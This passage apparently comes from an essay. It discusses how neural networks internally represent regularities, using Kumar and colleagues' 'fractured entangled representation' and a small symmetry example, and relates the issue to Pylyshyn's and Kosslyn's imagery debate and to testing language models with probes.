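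The neurons in the two networks, however, behave differently. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appear in early layers, and some neurons correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained copy, the patterns are disorganized until the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network might alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the copy it usually just distorts the picture.

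A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose one system computes the height of a symmetrical shape as

y = w|x|

while another uses y = w₁x on the right and y = −w₂x on the left. If all the weights are 2, both give a height of 6 at x = 3 and at x = −3. Raising w to 2.5 changes both heights to 7.5, but raising only w₁ to 2.5 gives 7.5 on the right and 6 on the left. The first system stores the symmetry once, while in the second it depends on two weights that happen to match.

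Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it splits one regularity into unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They say the disorder remained when they looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once, which is their answer to the possible objection that the copy only looks disorganized because they examined individual neurons.

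The networks are organized differently, but both calculate a color from coordinates, so the difference is not the one the two sides of the imagery debate had in mind. The researchers can plot a neuron's activity across all pixels as a picture, but that picture plays no part in how the network works, because the network processes each pixel separately.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar problems. GPT-3, for example, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but made mistakes with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Such errors suggest that it did not use one general method for addition. Newer models make fewer of these errors, but the skull example shows that a system can be fractured inside without making any.

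### Where the comparison with people fails

Response times are less informative for language models than for people. A standard model runs the same sequence of layers for each token it produces, whether the question is about a rotation of 30° or 150°. The closest equivalent to response time is the length of the model's written reasoning. However, the model may have learned from human writing that larger rotations require more steps, and its training text may include descriptions of the original experiments. Pylyshyn's objection about tacit knowledge is therefore at least as serious for models as for people.

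Pylyshyn's distinction between knowledge and functional architecture is harder to apply to neural networks than to people. Engineers know exactly which operations a network can perform, which is more than psychologists know about the mind. But the network's weights contain both its general methods and the facts it has learned, and nobody has a reliable way to separate them.

Kosslyn's argument from the layout of visual cortex has no direct counterpart in most language models, because a neuron's position within a layer does not matter. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, does not change what the network computes. A depictive representation in such a network would therefore have to be functional, with distances defined only by how later layers use the activations. Researchers could test for this by shifting an object's represented position in small steps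 and checking whether the model's answers about all the other objects change to match.

Researchers could also check their methods on networks whose format they already know, such as Magnan and Kozlowski's. If probes and interventions found the coordinates in that network's workspace but also falsely detected a grid of filled cells, researchers could not trust the same methods to identify the format in an ordinary model. Psychologists could never run such a check because they had no brain whose format was known.
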